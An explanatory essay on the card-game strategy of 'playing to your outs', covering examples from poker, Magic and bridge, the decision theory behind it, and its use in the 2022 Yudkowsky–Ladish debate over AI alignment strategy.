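# Playing to Your Outs: Planning for the Worlds Where You Can Still Win

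## What an out is in poker, Magic and bridge

Playing to your outs is a rule for choosing a move when nearly every way the game could go ends in defeat. An out is a card, or some other event, that must occur for a losing player to have a chance of winning. Playing to an out means choosing the plan that does best if it occurs, without believing that it will. The rule comes from card games, but since 2022 people who think an AI catastrophe is likely have argued over whether it also suits their situation.

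Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card. Forty cards remain in her deck, and two of them are copies of that card. She also has one resource left, which she can use now to strengthen her position or save for next turn. Either way, she loses if she doesn't draw the card. If she does draw it, she will win four times in five if she saved the resource, but only one time in five if she used it.

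A *world* is one complete way things could be, including the facts the player cannot see. Here, each possible order of the forty cards, combined with each hand her opponent might hold, is a separate world. She does not know which world she is in, but the top card is the one she needs in one out of twenty of them.

*Conditioning* on something means assuming it is true, then working out what would be best and how likely other things would be. Conditional on drawing the card, saving the resource is better, 80% against 20%. Conditioning does not change the chance of drawing the card, which is still 2 in 40, and she should use that figure if anyone offers her a bet on it.

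*Expected value* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected value is the chance of winning. Saving the resource gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and spending it gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Planning for a card that will probably not come therefore raises her chance of winning from 1% to 4%.

### Counting outs in poker

In Texas hold'em, a common form of poker, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then deals five shared cards face up, three together and the last two one at a time, with rounds of betting along the way. The best five-card hand wins. A flush, five cards of one suit, beats most other hands.

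A poker player holds two spades and sees two more among the first three shared cards. She needs one more spade for a flush. The deck has thirteen spades and she can see four, so she has nine outs. If the fourth shared card isn't a spade, she has seen six cards and 46 remain unseen. Some of those are in other players' hands, but she doesn't know which, so each of the 46 is equally likely to come next. Her chance of making the flush on the last card is 9/46, or 19.6%. Before the fourth card is dealt, her chance of missing on both cards is 38/47 × 37/46, or about 65%, so her chance of making the flush is about 35%.

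That is her chance of making a flush, which may differ from her chance of winning. Matthew Hilger, in a column for Card Player, complains that players use the word "out" in two senses and lose money by confusing them. In the loose sense, an out is any card that improves your hand, while in the strict sense it must make yours the winning hand. Only the strict sense is useful for making decisions.

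Suppose a poker player holds the ace and seven of spades, and the four shared cards are the king and eight of spades, the four of diamonds and the two of hearts. Her opponent holds the two red eights, which gives him three of a kind. Any of the nine remaining spades would complete her flush. But the four and two of spades would each also put a pair on the table, giving her opponent a full house, which beats a flush. She has only seven outs, because those two cards would improve her hand but she would still lose.

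A player is *drawing dead* when no card can give her the winning hand. Hilger's example is a player with two high unpaired cards and one card to come, against an opponent who already has two pair. Even if the last card matches one of her high cards, she will have only one pair, which loses. She may still think she has a chance and keep putting chips in.

The opponent's cards are usually hidden, so players can't be certain that an out is good. Hilger therefore counts fractions of outs. Three aces that would each win about two-thirds of the time count as two outs. Against two opponents, the same aces might win only a third of the time and count as one. He calls these discounted outs "douts", a term from Mike Petriv's *Hold'em Odds Book*. With eight douts among 46 unseen cards, the odds are 38 to 8 against, or a little over 17%. This percentage accounts for both whether the card will come and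 whether it will be enough to win, and players tend to forget the second.

### Jones against Ruel

Magic: The Gathering is a trading-card game in which each player normally starts with 20 life and loses on reaching zero. Players bring their own decks, usually sixty cards with at most four copies of any card other than basic lands, and draw one card a turn. Creatures stay on the table and can attack turn after turn. Burn spells do their damage once, and most let the player choose whether to hit a creature or the opponent.

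The best-known case of playing to an out in Magic comes from the semifinals of Pro Tour Honolulu, a professional tournament that ran from 3 to 5 March 2006, according to MTG Wiki's *Craig Jones*. Craig Jones of England faced Olivier Ruel of France. Jones's deck used fast, low-mana creatures to reduce an opponent's life total until burn spells, which deal damage directly, could win the game, according to MTG Wiki's *Standard RGW Aggro Zoo deck*.

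By the deciding fifth game, that plan had stalled. *Char To The Face*, Snyder's 2012 interview with Jones, describes the position. Ruel was back up to seven life and had removed Jones's creatures, while Jones was at six. Ruel attacked with a Spirit token for one damage and the creature Hand of Cruelty for two, which left Jones at three. Jones had Char, a burn spell that does four damage.

The obvious play was to kill Hand of Cruelty. It was dealing two of the three damage Jones took each turn, and the commentator Mike Flores thought he should use Char on it. According to Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, the other commentator wanted Jones to aim Char at Ruel. Jones did, and Ruel fell from seven life to three. Ruel told him to slam the next card down. Jones turned over Lightning Helix, a burn spell that deals exactly three damage. Snyder says winning the match instead of losing it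 was worth an extra $16,000 in prize money, and that figure has been part of the card's nickname ever since.

Killing the creature would have left Ruel at seven life, and no burn spell in Jones's deck does more than four damage, so Jones would have needed two good draws and enough time to make both. He told Snyder that this play "merely delays Olivier's victory for a turn", and that he was surprised anyone saw it differently. Wizards of the Coast says it would have given him a few more turns, but that he would still have lost. That is slightly too strong, since two burn spells in a row might have won. Still, Jones chose the play that needed one lucky card over the play that needed two, and according to MTGGoldfish's *GOAT Magic*, Ruel was going to win on his next turn.

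The number of cards that would have saved Jones is hard to establish. In his 2006 report, *The $16,000 Lightning Helix*, Jones treats the full set of Char and Lightning Helix as fixed parts of the deck, presumably four of each, and wants three or four copies of Flames of the Blood Hand, which does four damage to a player. Helix and Flames together gave him at most eight outs, minus any he had already drawn. The Shocks in his deck were not outs, because Shock does two damage and would have left Ruel on one life.

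The remaining copies of Char are harder to count, because Char also does two damage to the player who casts it. If the first one took Jones from three life to one, as Snyder's order of events implies, a second would have killed both players at once, which is a draw in Magic. It would have helped Jones but was not quite an out. Players also swap cards between games, so the deck Jones had in game five may have differed from the one he registered. Giant Solifuge, a creature he kept in reserve, can attack on the turn it arrives and might have added to the number of outs.

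If his library had 45 cards, eight outs would have given him about an 18% chance of drawing one, and four outs about 9%. MTGGoldfish's *Epic Moments in Professional Magic* credits Jones with "playing to his only outs". He deserves that credit for casting the Char, since drawing the Helix was luck.

### The phrase, and outs that are not cards

Magic players had the idea of playing to your outs before they had the phrase. StarCityGames' *Best-Laid Plans*, a strategy column from about late 2004, says that sometimes "the position forces your decision". In the last round of a state championship, its writer was going to lose on his opponent's next turn. He could win only by attacking with everything, so he planned to do that, although a single surprise blocker would have stopped him. He then drew well enough that the blocker didn't matter. The column gives the reverse advice to a player whose plan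 is going well, which is to plan as though the opponent has an answer, because preparing for one wastes little if he has none.

The word "out" was in use in Magic by 2006 at the latest. Jones uses it without explaining it in his tournament report, where he says that he had only one qualifying event left back home and that giving himself "one out" was a poor plan. In the same report he credits poker for another expression, "Fancy Play Syndrome", so "out" probably came from poker too.

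In July 2009 Damo da Rosa, in *PV's Playhouse*, described how he won the final of a qualifying tournament when he was about to lose. He would have lost with any line of play without a bluff, so he pretended to have made a clumsy mistake with his mana, the resource that pays for spells. He hoped his opponent would rush to finish the game and attack without one dangerous creature. If that creature had attacked too, the trick would have failed. Damo da Rosa conditioned his plan on his opponent's error, writing that he "had to count that he would misplay that part" and that, on that assumption, his own job was to play the rest well.

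The phrase was in print by 1 November 2010, when Elias wrote in *The Long & Winding Road* of "playing to outs in the face of likely defeat". In one of his examples, the out depended on his opponent's spells rather than a card in his own deck. He was about to lose, and his opponent had twenty life. He held seven spells, the last of them Tendrils of Agony, which takes two life for every spell that either player has cast that turn, including itself. His seven spells would take only fourteen life, so he could win only if his opponent cast three more that turn.

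The opponent's deck was full of spells that cancel other spells, so Elias led with cards he could do without, as bait. The opponent cancelled or tried to cancel three of them. Tendrils was the tenth spell of the turn, and it took exactly twenty life. A player who only counted the cards in his own library would have found no outs and given up. Elias had to see first that a win was possible, and know the other deck well enough to guess which spells his opponent would try to cancel.

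Sometimes that count is right, as in an example from Handy's *Winning Games You've Lost*. She imagines a deck made only of lands and Lava Spikes, a burn spell that does three damage. The opponent is at eight life and will win in two turns. The player needs three Lava Spikes but has fewer than three draws left, so even the best draws lose, and Handy advises conceding and moving on to the next game. Her method for less clear-cut positions also begins with working out the best possible series of draws and checking whether it wins. If it does, the player tries to make that series as likely as possible.

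The phrase has since spread to other games. *Midgame Week*, a strategy series for the digital card game Hearthstone, uses it as a title and describes the distinction as a gulf "between winning and not losing yet".

### Bridge and the favourable layout

Bridge players follow the same rule, though they mostly don't use the word "out". Two partnerships play thirteen tricks, and in each trick all four players put down a card and the best card wins. Before play, they hold an auction, and the winning side's final bid is its *contract*, a promise to take a certain number of tricks. One member of that side, the *declarer*, plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table and is called the *dummy*. Declarer's side loses points for each trick it falls short, called an *undertrick*.

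When a contract can succeed only if the hidden cards lie in a certain way, the advice is to assume that they do and play accordingly. Say declarer needs two tricks from the ace and queen of hearts in dummy, and an opponent has the king. She leads a low heart from her own hand, so West must play before dummy does. If West has the king, declarer gets both tricks, because she can take the king with the ace if West plays it and play the queen if he doesn't. If East has the king, it beats the queen. Before any other evidence comes in, the chance that West has the king is about even. But the contract fails if East has it, so declarer plans for the deals where West does.

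In bridge, unlike in a single draw from a deck, assuming where one card is changes the odds on the rest. Players count four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack, and they usually open the bidding with twelve or more. Suppose West had the first chance to bid and passed, and has since shown up with an ace and a king, which make seven points. Declarer needs West to hold the king of hearts as well, which would bring the total to ten. If the queen of clubs is also missing, West is unlikely to have it, because with twelve points West would probably have bid. So declarer plays the clubs on the assumption that East has the queen, though without the first assumption she might have had no reason to favour either opponent.

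The three games differ in what a player loses when an attempt fails. A poker player can fold, which gives up the chips she has already put in the pot but saves the ones she would have added. So whether a flush draw with nine outs, a 19.6% chance, is worth continuing depends partly on how much she has to pay to see the next card.

Jones had nothing to lose by playing for his out. An unused Char was no use to him once the match ended, and losing in two turns was no worse than losing in one. Wizards of the Coast gives only two reasons to concede a game of Magic, to save time or to hide information for a later game. Elias takes the first seriously because, in a timed match, a player who spends half an hour on a thousand-to-one chance in game one may not have time to win the other two. That reason doesn't apply in a deciding game, since there are no later games to save time for.

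A bridge declarer is somewhere between the poker player and the Magic player. She cannot fold, but her opponents score points for every undertrick, and the line of play with the best chance of making the contract may also leave her three tricks short instead of one if it fails.

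## The case for planning as if the needed card will come

Wizards of the Coast argued for this rule in a March 2015 column for beginners, using one card as an example. A player is losing to an opponent with better creatures and can come back only if she draws End Hostilities next turn. That card destroys every creature on the table. She can play this turn normally or as though she were certain to draw it.

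The two plans differ in small ways. If she is going to destroy everything on the table next turn, a creature is safer in her hand, so she holds one back. She also blocks the opponent's big attacker with a creature that can't kill it. That would normally waste the creature, but it was going to die next turn anyway, and the block saves her four life.

If the card doesn't come, she loses whether or not she prepared for it. If it comes after she has played normally, she clears the table but has little life left and will probably lose. If it comes after she has prepared, she has more life and a spare creature, and will probably win. The column concludes that "it costs you nothing to play to your out".

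The column gives no percentages, so the ones below are invented, on the assumption that four of the forty cards in her deck are copies of End Hostilities.

| Plan | Wins if the card comes (10%) | Wins if it doesn't (90%) | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play normally | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Play to the out | 60% | 0% | 6% |

Playing to the out loses 94 games in 100, but it wins three times as often as normal play. According to the column, it is the better plan whether the deck has four copies of the card or only one. With one copy, the chance of drawing it falls to 2.5%, and the chance of winning falls to 1.5% when playing to the out and 0.5% with normal play, so the ratio is still three to one.

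### Why the odds of drawing the card drop out

A player's chance of winning with a given plan is an average over all the worlds she might be in, each weighted by its probability:

P(win | plan) = the sum, over all worlds, of P(world) × P(win | plan, world)

The upright bar means "given". In a lost world she loses whatever she does, so that world adds nothing to the sum under any plan. There may also be worlds that she has already won, where she wins whatever she does, and each of those adds its full probability under every plan. Only the open worlds are left, where her chance depends on what she does. The sum therefore becomes:

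P(win | plan) = P(already won) + P(open) × P(win | plan, open)

Only the last factor differs between plans. P(already won) is the same for every plan, and P(open) multiplies each plan's chances in the open worlds by the same positive number. So the plan that does best in the open worlds also does best overall, even if those worlds make up only a thousandth of the total.

P(open) does affect how much the right plan gains. In the End Hostilities example, playing to the out is 40 percentage points better if the card comes. That adds 4 points overall if the chance of the card is 10%, and 1 point if it is 2.5%. The right plan adds little when an out is very unlikely, but no other plan adds more.

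Not every world where the card comes is open. The player may draw End Hostilities and still lose under either plan, because her opponent is holding enough creatures to start again. Suppose that happens in 30% of the worlds where the card comes. Leaving those worlds out raises her chances under the two plans from 20% and 60% to about 29% and 86%, which is still a ratio of one to three. She can therefore condition on drawing the card without first working out which worlds are open. But if two cards could save her, she needs to know how likely each is relative to the other.

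The derivation depends on three conditions. One is a win-or-lose payoff, where all wins are equally good and all losses equally bad. Otherwise the player has to consider more than her chance of winning. A bridge declarer, for example, also has to consider that she might fall three tricks short instead of one.

The case for planning this way also requires that no plan can win the games where the card doesn't come. In the End Hostilities example, if normal play could win even one in twenty of those games, it would be the better plan, winning 6.5% of all games against 6% for planning around the card.

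Finally, the probabilities of the worlds must not depend on the plan. A shuffled deck meets this condition, because holding back a creature doesn't move End Hostilities to the top. An opponent's mistake also meets it if the opponent's character counts as part of the world, even though a good bluff makes a mistake more likely. When Damo da Rosa pretended to have misused his mana, the bluff didn't change whether his opponent was someone who would fall for it. It won in the worlds where the opponent was such a person, and in the other worlds Damo da Rosa was going to lose anyway.

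### Savage's businessman

The same reasoning appears in decision theory as the sure-thing principle. Savage (1988), in *The sure-thing principle*, an extract from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. "Seeing that he would buy in either event, he decides that he should buy."

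Savage then adds a version that fits the card player better. Suppose someone would definitely prefer one act if an event happened, and wouldn't prefer the other act if it didn't. Then they should definitely prefer the first act now, unless they think the event virtually impossible. The player would much rather have prepared if End Hostilities comes, and she has no preference if it doesn't, so she should prepare. The event only has to be possible, which corresponds to a P(open) above zero.

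He admits that the principle seldom settles a decision. Usually one act is better in some worlds and another is better in others, so a person has to weigh the worlds by their probabilities. A nearly hopeless game is unusual because the player's choice makes no difference in most worlds. The plans then lead to different results in far fewer worlds, and sometimes, as with End Hostilities, the player draws the same card in all of them.

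Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman illustrates dominance, the rule that you should reject an act if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Savage's formal axiom instead says that a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. In their example, a bettor chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if horse A wins and a ticket that pays $100 if horse B wins. If both tickets also paid $100 when horse C wins, she should still choose the same one, because the added money is the same on both. The lost and already won worlds drop out of the derivation above for the same reason. It wouldn't matter if a sponsor promised the losing player a consolation prize whenever End Hostilities failed to come, as long as she got it under either plan.

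The principle also requires that the plan not change the odds. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The election is now for mayor, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. The businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the purchase is worth 1 to him whoever wins, that he loses 10 if the Democrat wins, and that buying raises the Democrat's chance from 40% to 60%. He would be glad to own the property under either mayor. But buying gains him 1 and raises his expected loss by 2, because it makes the mayor he fears more likely.

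Jeffrey's remedy was to use the principle only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this is too strict, because the principle fails only when the act causally influences the state. Suppose players who hold back creatures also tend to put more copies of End Hostilities in their decks. Holding back a creature would then be correlated with drawing the card, but it still wouldn't help anyone draw it, so the argument for holding back would be just as good. In Pearl's version, the event must be equally probable whichever act the person chooses. His proof is the same as the one above, since overall utility is a weighted average with the same weights for both acts.

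### Cautious and bold players

A win-or-lose payoff has only two outcomes, so the rule doesn't depend on how much a rational person may avoid risk, which decision theorists have argued about since the 1950s.

In the standard theory, people maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person. A cautious person values a second $50 less than the first, so she would rather have $50 for certain than a coin flip for $100. But she needs at least three amounts of money to show this preference. With one prize for winning and one for losing, as Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, explain, her expected utility is

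p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose)

where p is her chance of winning. Since she prefers winning, this always rises with p. Someone terrified of losing and someone who doesn't much mind would give the two outcomes very different values, but both would choose a 6% chance of winning over a 2% chance.

Some critics think the standard theory is wrong about risk. Their best-known evidence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices. The first was between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second was between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the chance of $5 million in the first case and the certain million in the second. Whatever values we assign to the three amounts, these two choices can't both maximize expected utility.

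Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that a person can rationally give the worst case more weight than its probability calls for. She values a gamble by starting with the value of the worse outcome and adding the possible gain, multiplied by a function r(p) of its probability p instead of by p itself. With r(p) = p², a coin flip for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values each dollar equally.

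Her theory still ranks the card player's plans in the same order. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that cautious person values the 6% plan at 0.0036 and the 2% plan at 0.0004. The ranking holds for any r that rises with p. It fails for someone who looks only at the worst case, because her r is zero unless the win is certain. She would value both plans at zero, so she would have no reason either to prepare for the card or to play normally. Unlike the card player's choice, Allais's puzzle needs a third prize. If the $5 million became $1 million, the first choice would be an easy one between a 10% and an 11% chance of the same money. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) adapts Buchak's theory further.

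Experimenters have tried to use this result to remove people's caution by rewarding participants with points, each of which slightly raises their chance of winning a single prize. In theory, participants should then try to earn as many points as possible on average, however much they dislike risk. Berg and colleagues pooled three studies of auctions in which the highest of four bidders wins and pays what they bid. Cautious people bid too much in such auctions, giving up profit for a better chance of winning.

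When bidders earned dollars, their bids rose above the risk-neutral level by about 11 cents for each extra dollar the item was worth to them. When they earned chances at a prize instead, the increase was about 5 cents for beginners and under 1 cent for people who came back for a second session. For people who had already bid for dollars, however, it stayed at 11 cents.

Later results are also mixed. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports a statistically significant shift toward risk neutrality. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk neutral. These results suggest that people don't reliably maximize their chance of a prize even when nothing else is at stake, but they give a player no reason to prefer the plan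 with less chance of winning.

### Planning on the card without expecting it

The player who holds back a creature for End Hostilities chooses her plays as if she will draw the card, but she still needs the real odds for other decisions. In the first game of a timed match, for example, she should use her 6% chance of winning to decide whether to concede. If she thought it was 60%, she would keep playing for too long.

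*How to Make Decisions*, a 2018 CoolStuffInc column by Mike Flores, gives an example where the out was an opponent's mistake. Flores was the commentator who had wanted Craig Jones to kill the creature. In a semifinal at Pro Tour Philadelphia, Kenji Tsumura tried to destroy an important creature belonging to Ryan Cimera. Cimera replied with a spell that protects a creature from one colour, named by the player who casts it. The destroy effect came from a black card, but Tsumura had attached it to a green spell, so Cimera had to name green to save the creature.

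Instead of conceding, Tsumura asked which colour, and Cimera said black. Flores says the chances were not in Tsumura's favour, and that his job was to ask anyway. If Cimera had answered correctly, Tsumura would have been no worse off than if he had conceded.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction, the practice of predicting the future from the past, in much the same way. As Briesen explains in *In Defence of Science*, Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but he tried to prove that it is guaranteed to do no worse than any other method and may do better. He compared someone who uses induction to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. The doctor can recommend the operation without predicting that it will work. An article in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* likens his argument to a Hail Mary pass,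 the long throw that an American football team tries when it is losing and has no time for anything else. The pass is the best play available if every other play is certain to fail, even though it looks reckless.

People find it hard to plan for a world they think is probably not the real one. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested this with an election. A computer draws a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones, and the participant has to vote for a colour without seeing the ball. Two computer voters both vote white if the ball is white, and vote for different colours if it is black. The participant wins $5 if the majority names the right colour.

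White is the more likely colour, but if the ball is white, the two computers have already decided the election correctly. The participant's vote matters only if the ball is black, so she should vote black. Voting black wins every time, while voting white wins only 70% of the time. Yet 84.8% of participants voted white.

Esponda and Vespa asked another group to choose on the assumption that their vote mattered, and 46% still voted white. In a third version, they told people the only case in which their vote mattered but didn't ask them to imagine being in it. This did not reduce mistakes by a statistically significant amount. Knowing when their vote mattered was apparently not enough, and participants did better when asked to choose as if they were in that case.

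The advice to play *as though* the card will come may therefore work better than the instruction to maximize the chance of winning, even though both recommend the same move. It gets the player to picture the table after End Hostilities, where a creature in hand is useful and the one she was protecting is gone. The experiment used no card players, so this is a guess about why the phrase caught on, but it fits what happened.

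### When you are ahead, ask how you could lose

The voter in that experiment was ahead. She had already won in seven cases out of ten, and her decision mattered only in the worlds where she could still lose. The derivation covers her case too, because worlds already won drop out just as worlds already lost do. A player who is ahead should therefore work out how she could still lose and plan for those worlds.

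The End Hostilities column also reverses its example, so that the opponent is losing and needs the card. The leader will win if it doesn't come, so she should play as though it will and hold back some creatures to replace the ones it destroys. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the opponent has a 10% chance of drawing it. If it comes, the leader wins 30% of the time after committing everything and 70% of the time after holding some creatures back. Her overall chance of winning is then 93% with the first plan and 97% with the second. This gain of 4 percentage points is the same as the losing player's gain in the original example, from 2% to 6%.

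Leaders miss those points because the careless plan usually wins. In an article for Face to Face Games, a player describes a game he had nearly brought under control. He was at eleven life and held two cards that would deal with the opponent's creatures over the next two turns. He chose not to block an attack so that his creature could deal two damage instead. As a result, he was at five life rather than seven after the opponent's next attack, and the opponent finished him with Arrow Storm, a burn spell that could deal five. He would have won easily without dealing the two damage. He only needed to stay above five life, but he had been thinking about how to win a game he was already winning.

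The leader's version depends on the same conditions. She gives up nothing by holding back creatures only if she still wins whenever the card doesn't come. If attacking more slowly gives the opponent three extra turns to draw it, the card becomes more likely to come, and the plan only works if those odds stay the same.

When players began recommending the two questions for life outside the game, others soon pointed out that the questions work only when the payoff is all or nothing. "How do I win?" suits someone with nothing more to lose, while "how do I lose?" is for someone who has nothing more to gain. A student who needs only a pass, and is sure to get one if she takes the exam, can spend the last week making sure she doesn't miss it. If her grade matters too, she should probably spend some of that week studying.

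## The case against assuming an unlikely world

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected something very close to this rule in a post published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. The post announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time to survive, so people should at least help it die with slightly more dignity.

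Given the date, readers wondered whether Yudkowsky meant it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". But Yudkowsky had been talking this way for months. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of quotations, includes one from November 2021 in which he sees no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could still prepare for an "unknown miracle" by trying to die with more dignity, which would leave them better placed if one came.

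Yudkowsky measures this kind of dignity by how much a project improves humanity's odds of survival, so giving up earns none. In the post's questions and answers, one questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world, but strong arguments suggest that it can't work. He asks whether he should act as if it will, since everyone dies anyway if those arguments are right. Yudkowsky says no, rejecting the same reasoning the card player used about End Hostilities.

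### Which worlds have survivors

The questioner assumes that if anyone survives, it will be because his scheme worked. Yudkowsky thinks survival would mostly come from people keeping their beliefs in line with the evidence, however bleak, and improving their poor chances until something turned out easier than expected and they had the resources and sanity to take advantage of it. He doesn't expect this to happen, since most surprises in a difficult project make it harder. But he thinks a lucky surprise of some kind is much more likely than the particular one a given scheme depends on.

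All of this is consistent with the argument for planning around a needed card, because that argument holds only if no plan can win without the card. Yudkowsky in effect denies that AI risk meets this condition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheme depends on an assumption with a 1% chance of being true, and that there is a 3% chance of some helpful surprise. The two never happen together, and every other world is lost. A group can commit everything to the scheme, or it can prepare more generally, for example by training researchers and studying how AI systems work.

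| Plan | Wins if the assumption is true (1%) | Wins if there is a surprise (3%) | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the scheme | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Prepare generally | 10% | 40% | 1.3% |

If the group conditions on its scheme being workable, it compares the scheme's 50% chance of winning with general preparation's 10% and commits to the scheme. If it conditions on being in an open world, it has to count both columns. The open worlds have a combined probability of 4%, and within them the scheme wins 12.5% of the time and general preparation wins 32.5%. The rule is to condition on the open worlds. Conditioning on one's own scheme is a safe shortcut only if no other plan can win where the scheme fails.

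In the example, committing to the scheme would be the better plan if the chance of a surprise were below 1%, or if general preparation were of little use when the surprise came. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on both the chance of a surprise and the value of general preparation. He estimates neither, and both would be hard to estimate because the surprise is by definition something that nobody has thought of.

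A commenter with experience of card games made a similar point a few days later. Sometimes one of a player's outs is that the next few turns won't be as bad as she fears. In that case, the commenter wrote, nearly any plan built around a particular card will do worse than ordinary good play.

### Piling up assumptions

Yudkowsky also doubts that people stop at one assumption. If there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". But he thinks people come across an unwelcome fact, tell themselves they are doomed if it is true, and decide they may as well assume it is false. Then they do the same with the next one. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less likely, and most of them don't keep count.

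Suppose someone has made five such assumptions, each independent of the others and 20% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, which is 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,000.

That is a tiny number, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If nobody can win unless all five assumptions hold, she is right to plan for the worlds where they do. A Magic player who can survive only by drawing five particular cards in a row should plan to draw all five.

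Planning for all five assumptions to hold is a mistake if some wins need only the first three. Those three all hold in 0.8% of worlds, and all five hold in only 0.032%. If she plans only for the 0.032%, she ignores 96% of the worlds where she might have won. Suppose her favourite plan wins 60% of the time when all five hold, and never otherwise. A less ambitious plan wins 20% of the time when all five hold, and 5% of the time when the first three hold but at least one of the others fails. Her favourite plan has about a 0.019% chance of success, and the less ambitious plan has about 0.045%, more than twice as much.

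The weak step is the thought "if that's true, I'm doomed", not the number of assumptions, which the mathematics doesn't limit to one. The thought could mean that no plan would work, which is a good reason to set that possibility aside, or only that the planner's current plan wouldn't work, which is a reason to look for a different one. Someone attached to her plan will easily confuse the two.

She will also confuse them more often as the list grows. Suppose she has an 80% chance of being right each time she decides that nobody could win without a certain assumption. If her errors are independent, the chance that she is right all five times in five decisions is 33%. Yudkowsky's limit of one makes sense as a precaution for people who know they make this mistake.

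The figure of 0.032% also depends on the assumptions being independent, and in practice they often won't be. If AI progress were slow, for instance, researchers would have more time to find an alignment method, and governments would have more time to agree on rules. Suppose the first assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each of the other four has a 60% chance if the earlier ones are true. Then the chance that all five are true is 2.6%, about eighty times the original figure. Multiplying the separate probabilities can therefore make a plan look much more hopeless than it is.

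### First estimates in an untested field

Yudkowsky next argues that people who think a scheme might work are nearly always wrong in a field like this one. Nobody has built an AI smarter than people, and nobody can fully test the safety measures beforehand. He compares the problem to designing rockets or securing computers, where things go wrong in ways the designers didn't foresee, and expects it to be worse than either. If a scheme looked certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If someone thought a scheme had a 40% chance, he would give it 0%.

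The same degree of overconfidence can produce both corrections, even though one halves the estimate and the other wipes it out, if a scheme has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose there are ten independent steps, and a planner overestimates the odds of success at each by a factor of seven. If she gives every step a 99% chance, she will think the whole scheme has a 90% chance, when it really has about 50%. If she gives every step a 91% chance, she will think the scheme has a 39% chance, when it really has about half of one percent. These numbers were chosen to fit the pattern, so they show only that it is possible, not that he is right.

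There is good evidence that first estimates are too optimistic, though nothing as extreme as this. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days. A thesis is a familiar kind of project with a known end, and the students knew that others had finished. People designing a way to control an AI smarter than themselves have no such record to go by, which is a reason to expect larger errors, although we can't tell from this how much larger.

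Even a large error doesn't change the choice if the scheme is the only way to win. The error matters when there is another plan, because overrating the scheme makes that plan look worse than it is.

It also matters if the true chance is zero, because then the scheme was never an out. A poker player who counts a false out, like the four of spades in the earlier flush example, can often find her mistake by looking at the table, but the inventor of an alignment scheme usually can't find such a mistake so easily.

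Yudkowsky adds that such schemes often do harm and take resources from better work, so trying one can reduce everyone else's chances. He discusses at length the example of lying to the public to keep it calm. He says that if good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with each other.

### Ladish's reply

The phrase "play to your outs" came up when a few people were discussing Yudkowsky's post and one of them, Eli Rose, pointed out that Magic players have a strategy for games they will probably lose. Jeffrey Ladish then wrote it up as *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022).

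He accepts Yudkowsky's premises that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should do whatever most improves its odds. He also thinks he is recommending the same strategy as Yudkowsky, but he objects to the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, and he didn't find that inspiring. He wanted to approach the problem like a Magic player who is losing badly and knows she will probably lose, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

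Ladish warns people not to take his phrase as permission to believe in their favourite scheme. He says AI risk is more complicated than Magic, and nobody can just wait for a particular card. A person who has no outs should spend most of her time looking for some, such as alignment methods that could work, unusually talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time.

He then distinguishes between "comfortable improbabilities" and "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any plan that could succeed will probably need several things to go right. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them, even if the others will probably fail.

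Suppose survival requires a working alignment method, a leading company willing to use it, and enough time to do so, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of getting all three is 0.1%. A researcher who raises the chance of a working method from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of getting all three to 0.2%. She should plan her work as though the company will be willing and there will be enough time, because her method is useless otherwise.

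It could therefore be sound to assume that some alignment method will work, if survival depends on it. Assuming that your own method will work is a comfortable improbability, because humanity might survive by using someone else's. A person who has spent years on one method can easily confuse the two assumptions. They can check which one they are making by asking whether anybody could win if it were false.

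Ladish's reply works less well as a defence of the phrase. He answers the worry about comfortable improbabilities by telling people not to assume them, and he concedes that the risk remains. One commenter on his post found these warnings unconvincing, thought the phrase gave "the illusion of having a strategy", and could imagine a hundred people following it at cross-purposes. Another, Joe_Collman, objected that people facing AI risk, unlike Magic players, do not know their outs.

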